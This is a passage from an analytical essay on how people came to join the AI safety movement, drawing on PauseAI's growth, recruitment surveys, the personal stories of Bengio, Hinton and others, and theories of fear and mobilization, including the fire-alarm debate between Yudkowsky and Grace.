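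*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, took the alliance approach much further. Its endorsers include PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, as well as an actors' union, a teachers' union, Christian groups and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation. A public petition for the declaration, *Sign if you agree protect people not Big Tech's profits* (2026), opened on 25 August and aims to become the largest public campaign on AI in history. Because it opened two weeks before Coxon's resignation, any surge in signatures would combine the effects of the warning and of a campaign already under way. A teacher who signs because her union asks her to has joined through a group she already belonged to, even if she is also frightened.

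September's sign-ups are the hardest thing for the organizational account to explain. PauseAI had no sudden increase in staff or money that month, and it could not have predicted Coxon's post. It did have a website, a recognizable name and a single demand. Miller had written months earlier that progress in AI would be the main cause of his group's growth, and that people who became worried would find PauseAI because it was easy to find online. An event can quickly add many people to an existing organization's mailing list, but the number who later march seems to depend on the organizers. PauseAI similarly maintains in its strategy that it has enough willing people and is held back by a shortage of "capacity to absorb and develop them", although one would also expect to read this in a request for funding.

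Another co-founder of PauseAI Australia, an IT worker, describes a first meeting with a politician's staff, who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The co-founder found this hard to believe, since about four fifths of Australians had told pollsters they were worried about the technology's downsides, but later concluded that worried people don't write to politicians unless somebody helps them. The chapter now gives new volunteers sample emails and offers to send an experienced member to their first meeting.

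PauseAI could probably settle part of this question with its September sign-up records, which must have dates and, in many cases, presumably a country or city. English readers on X could see Coxon's post wherever they lived, but PauseAI had active chapters in only some of those places. If sign-ups rose most near existing chapters, members were probably passing the news to people they knew. If they rose just as steeply in cities where PauseAI had never held a meeting, that would be very hard to explain unless strangers were joining.

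## What recruits say brought them in

Records of marches and sign-ups can show when people joined and perhaps where they live, but not whom they already knew, so researchers have to ask them. In published surveys, nobody seems to have asked a broad sample of people in AI safety whether they knew anyone in the movement before they became worried. The nearest evidence comes from a few surveys with slightly different questions, one set of interviews, and the stories of some well-documented individuals.

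### Surveys that nearly asked

AI Safety Support, a group that helps people enter the field, surveyed anyone interested in AI safety in early 2021, less than a year after GPT-3. The timing was good for learning whether GPT-3 had drawn people in, but the questions were about careers: what information people were missing, what would help them, and why they weren't already working on the problem. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* later reported the answers, along with those from a survey of 61 people for the course AGI Safety Fundamentals. Most of the 61 planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and only two said they would seek funding. Neither set of results gives the share who came through friends, books, videos or an AI system.

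The organizer of the 2021 survey said in a comment that AI Safety Support had never dealt with most of the respondents before. Judging by when the responses arrived, the organizer estimated that about half came from the audience of the YouTuber Rob Miles. Since 120 people answered the question about what would help them, around 60 may have been Miles's viewers.

A YouTube viewer can easily be a stranger to the movement, so this is some of the better evidence that strangers were arriving before ChatGPT. But these viewers heard an explanation from somebody already in the movement, and a friend may have sent them the link. And if an organizer advertises on a popular channel, many of the replies will come from its viewers, whatever the make-up of the field.

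The organizer also recalled that somewhere between 20 and 70 percent of respondents wanted help that already existed but that they didn't know about. The range is wide because it comes from memory. Still, someone with a friend in the field would probably have heard about the help, much as an opponent of the Three Mile Island restart whose neighbours were active would have known there was a group to join.

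Apart Research, which runs weekend research contests called Alignment Jams, came closer to the right question. In the same discussion, one of its organizers described an in-depth survey of 70 people that was "basically, 'what converted you'", and offered to share the results privately. Without those results, outsiders can't tell how many of the 70 named a friend, a book or a chatbot. The survey was also about arguments for AI risk, so people who were frightened by using GPT-3, rather than persuaded by an argument, may have been less likely to credit it.

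### One feeder community

Effective altruism has much better data on how its members found it, because it has surveyed them regularly since 2014. In the 2024 survey, 17.9 percent first heard of the movement from a personal contact and about 8 percent from a local or university group. Roughly three quarters first heard of it in other ways, such as through a podcast, a book or the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours.

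Personal contacts mattered more later on. When the survey asked what had been important for getting involved, 43 percent of men and 52 percent of women chose personal contacts. Respondents could choose several answers. The difference between hearing about the movement and getting involved is clearest when we separate highly engaged members from the rest:

| Route | First heard this way: less engaged | First heard this way: highly engaged | Important for involvement: less engaged | Important for involvement: highly engaged |
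|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 15.6% | 19.9% | 26.5% | 60.9% |
| Local or university group | 6.4% | 10.1% | 19.0% | 40.5% |
| 80,000 Hours | 18.2% | 13.9% | 55.8% | 62.1% |

Highly engaged members were only slightly more likely to have heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, but more than twice as likely to say that knowing people had helped them get involved. This fits the idea that an event or an article can interest someone and a friend can then get them to take part. Engagement may also partly explain the friendships, since people make friends at conferences and meetings.

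These figures describe only one of the communities that AI safety recruits from. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, and many people in AI safety may never have been effective altruists, including, as far as anyone knows, most PauseAI volunteers. The survey also asked how people found effective altruism, not how they came to AI safety. Someone could discover effective altruism through a podcast in 2018, make friends there, and take up AI safety after ChatGPT. They came to effective altruism as a stranger, but by 2022 they belonged to a group with close links to AI safety, so their move into the field would count as network recruitment.

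The answers also depend on who received the survey. About 18.5 percent of respondents reached it through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the share who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours from 15.8 to 11.5 percent. An AI safety survey advertised mainly on LessWrong would have the same problem, probably worse, because people who found the movement through a newspaper or a street protest might never see it.

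None of the listed routes was an AI system or a news event, although respondents could write in their own answer. News, even of a scandal, can still introduce people to a movement. Of the 65 respondents who first heard of effective altruism from a specific article, three named coverage of FTX or its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

### Why people signed the pause letter

In spring 2023, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signers of the Future of Life Institute's letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed 143 people, mostly the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly all the early signers at MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

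A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, who disagreed with almost every line of the letter but signed it anyway. The signers' worries included misinformation, fraud, autonomous weapons, lost jobs and people becoming too attached to chatbots. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

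Hardly any of them expected a six-month pause either. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. So for most of them, signing is poor evidence that they had joined a movement to prevent catastrophe, even though the letter was its best-known public appeal. Anyone who counted recruits from the list of signers would count Vardi and Koppel equally.

In the interviews, some signers were harsh about the companies. Benjamin Rosman, a South African robotics professor, called their approach "pretty reckless". But many declined to demonize the developers and blamed competition instead. Phillip Isola of MIT, who had spent a year at OpenAI, spoke of market forces and incentives toward power. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought one reason companies would not pause was that they didn't trust their rivals to do the same. These signers saw the structures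 that William Gamson feared organizers would overlook, which may be one reason so few of them sounded outraged.

GPT-4 came out eight days before the letter, but the signatures may not have been just a reaction to it. Struckman and Kupiec report that the Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication. If "weeks" is accurate, some of this outreach began before GPT-4's release. Several of the people interviewed had also been uneasy for much longer. Chuck Anderson of Colorado State University had been concerned for years about poorly reviewed AI research, and Andrew Barto had written in his reinforcement learning textbook about the danger of giving a machine the wrong goal.

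The students' questionnaire asked when and how each person had first heard about the letter. This comes close to asking what recruited them, but the paper doesn't tabulate the answers. If most had heard from the institute or a colleague, the early signatures came through network recruitment.

Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice president whom the students interviewed, had not signed. He regretted that his team had released facial recognition technology without foreseeing that governments might use it against their citizens, and he agreed wholeheartedly that the culture of computing had to change. One non-signer can't establish anything, but his case shows why researchers need to interview people who didn't sign, because if they often had the same worries as signers, those worries alone can't explain who signed.

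### Six routes in

Individual stories contain details that surveys miss. The table covers five named people and one anonymous caller. "None reported" in the second column means only that the published accounts mention no ties.

| Person | Ties before becoming concerned | Trigger | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Sherman, video producer | None reported | Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* | Started a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public |
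| Joep Meindertsma, software developer | None reported, but years of reading | GPT-3 and GPT-4 | Founded PauseAI |
| Guido Reichstadter, activist | None reported | ChatGPT, which made an old fear concrete | Turned to direct action against AI companies |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | Professional contact with safety researchers | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Signed the pause letter and began studying AI safety |
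| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Former students and colleagues at leading AI companies | Language models, and his own argument about digital computers | Left Google to speak freely |
| A father, 2026 | None reported | News of a teenager's suicide, then a LinkedIn post | Booked a call with an organizer |

Sherman fits the moral shock account best. He acted on unexpected information about something he thinks is indefensible, apparently without having a friend in the movement. He lives in Baltimore and had worked in television and video for decades. He told Transformer that until a couple of years ago he "didn't know anything about AI". Then he came across an article in which Yudkowsky predicted that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. Sherman says people are building systems they can't control, which experts say could kill everybody, and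 asks, "Why would we do that?" He now runs GuardRail Now, a nonprofit, and is president of the AI Risk Network.

An argument in a *TIME* article moved Sherman. The magazine published it a week after the institute's pause letter, which Yudkowsky thought asked for too little. GPT-4 may well have helped the article get published, since a mainstream magazine had less reason to print such a piece a year earlier. But Sherman's own account doesn't mention a chatbot doing anything astonishing.

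Meindertsma's story is almost the reverse. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Should we pause AI development* (2024), he said that for about seven years he had thought of AI safety as an abstract but interesting problem that somebody else would solve. GPT-3 and GPT-4 then persuaded him that the danger could arrive in his own lifetime. The letter inspired PauseAI's name, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

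He may have been a stranger in the strict sense, because neither account mentions friends in the movement. But the interviewer didn't ask, and in seven years of reading about the subject he may well have met someone who shared his interest. Seven people came to PauseAI's first protest, in Brussels. Meindertsma said that many early protesters were AI engineers, software engineers or others with technical backgrounds. They could judge GPT-4's abilities for themselves, but they were also more likely than most people to have met someone who worried about AI.

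Reichstadter told a similar story in UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). He first thought in college that very powerful AI could cause serious harm, and ChatGPT made the fear more concrete. He met another activist, Sam Kirchner, through PauseAI. Both were interested in civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow, and Reichstadter came to San Francisco in 2024. He may have become worried on his own, but a personal tie shaped what he did about it. He already had experience of protest, having climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 to oppose the Supreme Court's decision on abortion.

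### Two eminent newcomers

Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Both began warning about catastrophe from AI in 2023. They were new to the cause but had spent their careers among the people building AI.

Bengio's case is especially informative because he encountered the argument for AI risk several years before ChatGPT. In 2019 he reviewed a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about losing control of AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he understood Russell's argument but continued his research as before, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some. Over the next month or two its command of language impressed him more and more, and GPT-4 then improved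 on the deliberate reasoning he had thought was missing. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

He signed the pause letter and started reading more about AI safety. Russell's argument had been available to him for four years without changing what he did, but the performance of two AI systems changed that within about four months. This is the best individual evidence that a capability jump can bring someone into AI safety. It doesn't show that a jump can do so alone, because he already had the argument.

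Bengio was also not a stranger as defined here. He knew Russell's work well enough to review it before publication, and he thanks David Krueger, among others, for help with his essay. Krueger is a safety researcher who had been a student at Bengio's institute in Montreal. Having contacts in the movement evidently wasn't enough to recruit Bengio before 2023, which slightly favours events as the explanation.

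Hinton seems to have changed his mind more because of his own reasoning. He has said he was struck that a Google language model, which Google had described in April 2022, before ChatGPT, could explain why a joke was funny. He also had a theoretical reason to worry, which Bengio summarizes. Identical copies of a digital model can learn from different data on many computers, then combine what they have learned by exchanging exact numbers, whereas people have to explain things in speech, which carries only about 39 bits per second. Hinton concluded that an AI built on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically surpass it.

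So Hinton largely relied on his own interpretation of what he saw. Few members of the public could do this, however impressed they were by the same systems.

### Performance or interpretation?

Meindertsma, Reichstadter and Bengio already knew an argument about AI risk, and a machine's performance made it urgent to them. Sherman first learned such an argument from an article. This is what we would expect if a jump in capability changes how soon people think powerful AI will arrive but teaches them little about losing control of it. But four cases can't establish a pattern, and journalists and podcasters chose all four.

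Surveys of AI specialists offer a broader check, because specialists see what the machines can do whether or not they know the safety arguments. If seeing that were enough to cause concern, their concern should depend little on how much they had read about safety. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Similarly, in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, those who had thought more about human-level AI took the risk more seriously. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that only 39 percent of the nearly 100 researchers Vael Gates interviewed around that time had heard of AI alignment.

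These results favour interpretation, but causation could run in either direction. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety than people who find the idea silly. Bengio, for example, did much of his reading after he signed the letter.

PauseAI's British chapter puts more weight on AI's performance. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a bell curve of how much evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI. As AI improves, it passes more people's thresholds. The group bases this partly on conversations with new members and cites no survey. Even if it is right, interpretation could still play a large role, because someone who has never heard of the danger may not recognize a better chatbot as evidence of it.

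### Newcomers in 2026

On 22 May 2026, a former Google employee who organizes effective altruists in San Francisco posted on LinkedIn, urging laid-off technology workers to consider AI safety. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* reports that 27 people booked calls within 24 hours, and that many needed an introduction to the field, though the organizer had expected them to know it already. At least some of them were therefore probably strangers to AI safety.

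By early June, the organizer had spoken with about 11 people. Several had worked in trust and safety, the departments that deal with abuse on online platforms, and tended to assume that AI safety meant preventing harmful content. One caller worried that a generated image might contain satanic symbols. Another, the father in the table, had read about a teenager's suicide and wanted to know how to catch the harms that AI models cause.

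In the published account, an AI system's growing abilities don't seem to have brought in any of these callers. The father was reacting to a death, which is much closer to a moral shock than a chatbot's fluency is. Others had lost their jobs, and one wanted more fulfilling work that did more for the common good. They had time to spare, and someone with a familiar background had invited them. The post therefore mixes two kinds of recruitment. The callers may have known nobody in AI safety, but a shared former employer or a mutual contact on LinkedIn may have made them more willing to call.

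The organizer came to think people were hard to persuade about catastrophic risk unless they already thought like effective altruists, though being a parent or having read a book on AI safety could also help. By July, at least five people had applied to BlueDot Impact's courses because of the post, and one programme lead had won a place on a security residency. LinkedIn had displayed the post at least 118,000 times by then. We don't know how the callers compared with the people who saw the post and didn't call, so we can't say what made the callers different.

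Well-known newcomers get a different kind of introduction. Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley in February 2026, according to Transformer. His long-standing distrust of billionaires gave him a reason to listen. It isn't clear whether he was already worried about superintelligence or became more worried after meeting them, and the same is unclear in many less famous cases.

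### How the stories mislead

People tend to remember a gradual change as a turning point, and journalists prefer turning points too. Two accounts of Bengio's change of mind, both from August 2023, differ in this way. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT. In his own essay, he first tested it for mistakes, and his concern grew gradually over the winter and spring. TIME also says he took months to adjust, so the two accounts don't flatly contradict each other. But someone who read only the first sentence of TIME's account would think ChatGPT had shocked him into concern, while a reader of the essay would think he had gradually revised his judgment.

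Jasper and Poulsen's survey of animal rights protesters has the same weakness. Someone who joined AI safety in 2023 and tells the story in 2026 has also had three years to learn which kinds of story people in the movement like to hear.

Fame also distorts the evidence, because recruits who win prizes or found organizations get interviewed, while an ordinary volunteer might leave a comment on a forum. The Australian IT worker who lobbies politicians for PauseAI left one under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. The volunteer had never done advocacy before and feels unsuited to it, but doesn't mention what prompted them to join or whether they knew anyone in the group. We know least about members like this, though most are probably more like this volunteer than like Bengio.

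The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of accounts from people who never joined. Many people must have read Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, felt uneasy, and gone back to work. Many more used ChatGPT and never connected it with extinction. We know from Sherman's account that the article was enough for him, but to learn why it wasn't enough for other readers, we would have to find some of them and ask whether they had friends to discuss it with.

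### A survey that could settle it

For a better survey, researchers would use membership records to draw random samples of people who had applied for a course, signed up with a campaign group or taken a job in the field, and analyse the three groups separately. They would compare people who joined in the month after each event with people who joined in the months before it. They would also ask the same questions of members of the public who had heard about the event but hadn't joined anything.

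The order of the questions matters. If the first one mentions ChatGPT, many people will remember ChatGPT. A reasonable order would be:

1. What first made you concerned about advanced AI, and roughly when? (Respondents answer in their own words.)
2. At that time, how many people did you know who worked on AI safety, campaigned about it or often talked about it? Did you belong to any group or online forum that discussed it?
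3. Had you already heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction? Where?
4. Did you see for yourself what an AI system could do, or did you hear somebody explain what it meant? Which came first?
5. Did you think anyone in particular was to blame, and could they have acted otherwise?
6. Between becoming concerned and joining, did you meet anyone in the movement? Did anyone ask you to join?

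The second and sixth questions separate people who were strangers when they became worried from people who were still strangers when they joined. Reichstadter, for example, may have been a stranger when he became worried but not when he joined. Researchers could check some dates against application forms and old forum accounts, and ask the same people again a year later to see how much their stories had changed.

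Neither theory predicts a particular share of strangers. What they disagree about is how the share should change after an event. Suppose that a fraction b of recruits are normally strangers, that joining rises to k times its usual rate, and that a fraction x of the extra recruits are strangers. The new share is

(b + (k − 1)x)/k

If 40 percent of recruits are normally strangers and joining triples, the possibilities look like this:

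| What the event does | Strangers among the extra recruits | Strangers among all recruits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Members recruit more of their friends | 40% or fewer | 40% or fewer |
| Some of both | 70% | 60% |
| People join entirely on their own | 100% | 80% |

The 40 percent is only an example, since nobody knows the real figure. Surveys with just 200 people in each sample could detect a rise from 40 to 60 percent, because the margin of error on the difference would be just under 10 points.

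A rise in the share of strangers would count against a purely network account, but we would still need answers to the fifth question to tell whether the new recruits felt a moral shock. Jasper allows that shocked people may already have friends in the movement, so a flat share wouldn't refute him. Walsh's idea predicts more specifically that the extra strangers should come mainly from the people the event imposed something on, such as Australians after the Medicare breach.

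Even if most recruits were strangers, friends could still matter a great deal, because almost nobody in the general public knows anyone in AI safety. Suppose 1 percent do, and 80 percent of new recruits are strangers. The 1 percent with a contact would then supply 20 percent of recruits, and the other 99 percent would supply the rest. Someone with a contact would be about 25 times as likely to join as someone without one ((20/1) ÷ (80/99)). Researchers can detect this difference only by comparing recruits with people who didn't join.

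The best people to ask now are the tens of thousands who signed up with PauseAI in September 2026. They joined less than three months ago, and the group presumably has their email addresses. Many may have done nothing since, and they will be less likely to reply than active volunteers, who by now have friends in the group. Researchers would need to send reminders, and perhaps offer payment, to people who don't reply, because they are the most likely to have joined without knowing anyone.

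## What fear and urgency did to mobilization

Many of the people who signed up with PauseAI in September 2026 were probably frightened, but presumably so were the few who later marched. Fear alone therefore can't explain who acts. Scholars of protest were slow to ask what else leads people to act. Until the 1960s, as Jasper recounts, observers used protesters' emotions to dismiss the protesters as irrational or immature. The next generation tried to show that protesters were rational by ignoring their emotions. Goodwin, Jasper and Francesca Polletta criticized both approaches in a 2000 article.

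Emotion is harder to study because one everyday word can cover very different feelings. "Anger" can mean a rush of panic at something hidden nearby or considered indignation at a callous government. Jasper therefore sorts feelings by how long they last and how people experience them. The AI examples in this table are illustrations that do not come from Jasper.

| Kind of feeling | What it is | A possible example in AI safety |
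|---|---|---|
| Urges | Bodily needs that are hard to ignore, such as sleep | A campaigner too tired to carry on |
| Reflex emotions | Quick reactions to one's surroundings, such as surprise or fear | A jolt on first using ChatGPT |
| Moods | Longer-lasting feelings with no direct object, carried from one setting to another | A background dread about the future |
| Affective loyalties | Lasting attachments and aversions, such as love, trust or distrust | Friendships in a local group, or distrust of AI executives |
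| Moral emotions | Approval or disapproval based on principles or moral intuitions | Indignation at companies for gambling with other people's lives |

Jasper complains that most writers treat reflex emotions as the model for all emotions, and so exaggerate how sudden and disruptive emotions are. A jump in AI capabilities is the kind of event that produces reflex emotions. But these fade within hours, so someone still volunteering a year later probably has friends in the group or a settled moral objection.

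Feelings can also lead people to leave a movement. In the Huk rebellion in the Philippines, leaders struggled to stop fighters from leaving to be with their wives and children. Someone who comes to believe the world has five years left might likewise decide to spend them at home rather than in the movement.

### How fear leads to action or withdrawal

Health researchers have studied frightening messages for decades, because a warning that makes one smoker quit makes another stop reading. The communication scholar Kim Witte proposed an explanation in 1992, called the extended parallel process model. If we add what sociologists say about blame, the sequence is roughly this:

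1. A person judges how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If either seems low, they lose interest.
2. If both seem high, they become frightened, and consider whether anything would reduce the danger and whether they could do it.
3. If the answer is yes, they try to deal with the danger. If it is no, they deal with the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, doubting the warning or giving up.
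4. If they also blame somebody for the threat, some of the fear turns into anger, and they know whom to put pressure on.

Blame and the belief that something can be done are separate, which gives four combinations:

| | Something useful to do | Nothing useful to do |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody to blame | Protest, petitions, lawsuits | Bitterness, or very rarely violence |
| Nobody to blame | Precautions, or research on the problem | Withdrawal |

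The psychologists van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears pooled studies of collective action in 2008. A sense of injustice and a belief that the group could succeed each correlated at about 0.35 with taking part or being willing to, so each accounted for about 12 percent of the variation between people. Identifying with the group had a correlation of similar strength. Most of the studies were correlational, and joining may also lead people to believe the group can succeed.

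For AI, both blame and the sense that something can be done look weak. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. Of the respondents, 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. Respondents also saw technological change as something that happens to them.

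A bigger threat can make ordinary action look less useful. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) explains why he no longer thinks that researchers who devote their careers to rogue AI are wasting their talent. He quotes the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin on OpenAI's October results: "The shock is immense. I am paralyzed." This is the kind of shock Stockdale describes, one that freezes people. A video version of the essay ended by telling viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate and talk to others. Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, called this "a ludicrous ending", because asking a senator for regulations seems absurdly passive if armageddon is coming.

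Foster's complaint is psychologically reasonable but weaker as an argument, because most large political changes depended on many people doing small, dull things, and we can't tell which actions work from the size of a threat. Still, campaigners who describe a catastrophe and then suggest a phone call have to explain how the call could affect the catastrophe.

MIRI may have left out a different step in the advertising campaign about extinction that it launched in November 2026. The forum user rcc objected in *rcc's Shortform* (2026) that the campaign's video didn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone. In rcc's view, the video made viewers feel bad about extinction, which they already opposed, and then asked them to reject superintelligence. Another user replied that plenty of people already distrusted AI companies and had heard that AI might kill everyone. If so,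 the advert would work mainly on people who already knew the argument, much as ChatGPT seems to have done.

### The fire alarm debate

People may also fail to act on fear because they are embarrassed to show it. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while the room began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when they were coughing.

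Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting. Everyone sees calm faces and concludes that there is no emergency, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. On his account, a fire alarm helps mainly by creating common knowledge. Everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. It works even though, he thought, it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. He argued that no advance in AI would let people act on their fear of AI without losing face in the same way, and that people waiting for such an advance should act now.

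Katja Grace (2021), co-founder of the research project AI Impacts, replied four years later. She tentatively accepts that shame about looking afraid suppresses caution, but doubts that fire alarms fix this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where diners had reportedly been reluctant to abandon their meals or leave without paying.

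Fire alarms get people out of buildings, and Grace thinks they do so in several ways at once. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise and, in a school or dormitory, signal that somebody in authority expects people to leave. They also give nervous people something to point to other than their own judgment. AI offers plenty of evidence that people can use in this way. For example, it is easier to say "Have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to say that AI seems scary.

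On this view, concern grows gradually. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Grace argues that people dealt with several real dangers in this way. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted bans on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but only because a smaller group of people had already become worried and investigated.

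### Did ChatGPT prove either of them right?

Yudkowsky's central prediction, that no AI release would make fear of extinction acceptable to everybody, has held up well. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

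Jacob Coxon's resignation was the event that people most readily called an alarm. In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Solnit (2026) wrote, "This is the week that someone pulled the fire alarm on AI," but she also described people who took the resignation for a publicity stunt. Sharp (2026) considers anxiety about AI rational, but a day earlier, in *Some of All Fears*, had called the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible". If the alarm had worked as Yudkowsky's theory requires, frightened people would no longer have had to worry about such comments.

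Grace was closer to right than Yudkowsky about how concern would develop. As she reads him, he expected people's uncertainty to persist largely unchanged until the technology arrived. But the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a cause of extinction rose in steps from 7 to 34 percent in less than four years, which looks more like people gradually discussing a smell of smoke. She was also right about what kind of event would come nearest to an alarm. She wrote that Stephen Hawking's warning was arguably more like one than AlphaGo was, because someone else had taken responsibility for judging the danger. By the same reasoning, Coxon's post was more like an alarm than ChatGPT was. But Grace was agnostic about whether an alarm would ever come, so events could hardly have proved her wrong about that.

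A survey could test whether embarrassment still keeps people from acting. Researchers would ask people whether they fear extinction from AI and how many others they think do. If half are afraid but most think only a tenth are, pluralistic ignorance is part of the reason so few act. If their guesses are about right, pluralistic ignorance isn't a reason, and the explanation may be that agreeing with a pollster takes no effort.

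### Firebell

Grace observed in her 2021 essay that fire alarms don't occur in nature. People build them and decide in advance what everyone should do when they ring. She joked that somebody could arrange for alarms to ring in every building when GPT-7 came out.

In November 2026, Grace (2026) proposed a membership group called Firebell in *Memo*. People would join by endorsing a short statement that calls AI an emergency and a grave danger to everyone. They would then "make noise" by talking to relatives at Thanksgiving, writing to politicians, wearing bell earrings, or ringing real bells across a city at eight every evening. They might also ring bells outside an AI company when it took another dangerous step. Members would be able to help one another on a private forum, and the group might rank them by how many people they had recruited.

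The design follows from the earlier essay. If no machine can make fear respectable, many people announcing their fear together might. A bell at eight o'clock also comes close to creating common knowledge, because everyone who hears it knows that the neighbours heard it too. It also gives frightened people something to do that evening, which may keep some of them from withdrawing.

Firebell's instruction, however, is mostly to spread the alarm. A fire alarm works partly because people know they should go outside, and Firebell's members would still need somebody to tell them what to do. The vagueness may be deliberate, since Grace keeps to a single statement partly to limit drift in the message. Firebell would also recruit largely through its members' families and friends. The movement needs to organize this in November 2026, so it evidently can't rely on events to bring people in.

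### What shorter timelines changed

Urgency affects which kinds of work seem worth doing. Suppose that a person's median estimate for the arrival of very powerful AI is m years away, and that the chance is the same in every year. The probability that training which takes t years will finish in time is then

2^(−t/m)

| Median estimate | Five-year doctorate | One-year master's | Three-month course |
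|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| 5 years | 50% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 years | 31% | 79% | 94% |

Shorter timelines greatly weaken the case for a doctorate but hardly affect the case for a short course. So a capability jump that makes people more worried should push them toward courses, policy work and campaigning, even if it also makes research seem more important. The faster growth of non-technical jobs since 2022 fits this, though new government offices explain much of it.

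Urgency can also lead people to leave AI companies. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in ‘Gambling with our lives’ that Coxon's departure was the latest of several. He had worked on pretraining research, which makes models more capable, so his departure meant one fewer person building AI, but he did not necessarily move into AI safety.

Demands grew as well. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause. A week later, in *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt. By September 2026 ordinary Americans were petitioning for a ban on superintelligence. A six-month pause makes little sense to someone who thinks the problem will take decades to solve, so the larger demands may reflect pessimism about safety research as much as short timelines.

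Some activists began to break the law. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported in August that Wynd Kaufmyn had gone to jail after locking OpenAI's doors during a protest. It called her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. She said she was "sounding the alarm".

Researchers have taken to the streets too, more cheerfully. After a rally at the Massachusetts State House on 14 November 2026, Fantl and Riggs (2026) decided that the chants needed improvement. For *Scoring AI safety rally chants*, eight AI safety researchers gathered in a small room, shouted each chant four to six times, and rated it for ease, fun and message. We can't judge from eight friends' ratings what would move a crowd, but Holly Elmore's view that people who understand AI safety dislike protesting may need some revision. Sociologists have long noted that shouting together creates enthusiasm and solidarity,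 which fear alone doesn't.

### Resignation

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI was adopting a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem in time and should aim to fail less embarrassingly. In the post, an imagined reader asks whether this is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky gives an ambiguous answer.

The essay proposed measuring dignity by the log-odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, then in bits the log-odds are

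log₂(p/(1 − p))

Raising the probability of survival from 1 to 2 percent adds about 1.01 bits, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent adds only about 0.06. Someone who thinks survival very unlikely can therefore achieve a lot by this measure without expecting to win. In terms of Witte's model, Yudkowsky replaced a goal that seemed out of reach with one that people could make progress on. He also warned readers not to treat desperation as a reason to abandon ordinary ethics.

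The essay came out almost eight months before ChatGPT, so resignation could arise without that shock. No one seems to have counted how many readers the essay discouraged. MIRI itself stayed active, and seems to have turned to the public because it despaired about research. Yudkowsky wrote his article for *TIME* a year after the essay and published a book with Soares in 2025, and by late 2026 MIRI was buying advertisements.

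Others worried that the urgency never let up. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) repeats a friend's comparison of this urgency to a Shepard tone, a set of overlapping notes that loops but seems to rise forever, because disaster seems imminent every year. Valentine suggests that if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically the same as it did in June 2025, people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

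Valentine's test is fair, and it is useful because Valentine set it in advance. The autumn of 2026 already feels quite different from mid-2025, with AI solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics and breaking into real computer systems. But faster progress isn't the same as doom, and people can be right that AI is speeding up while still wearing themselves out with worry about doom.

### Do warnings about extinction work?

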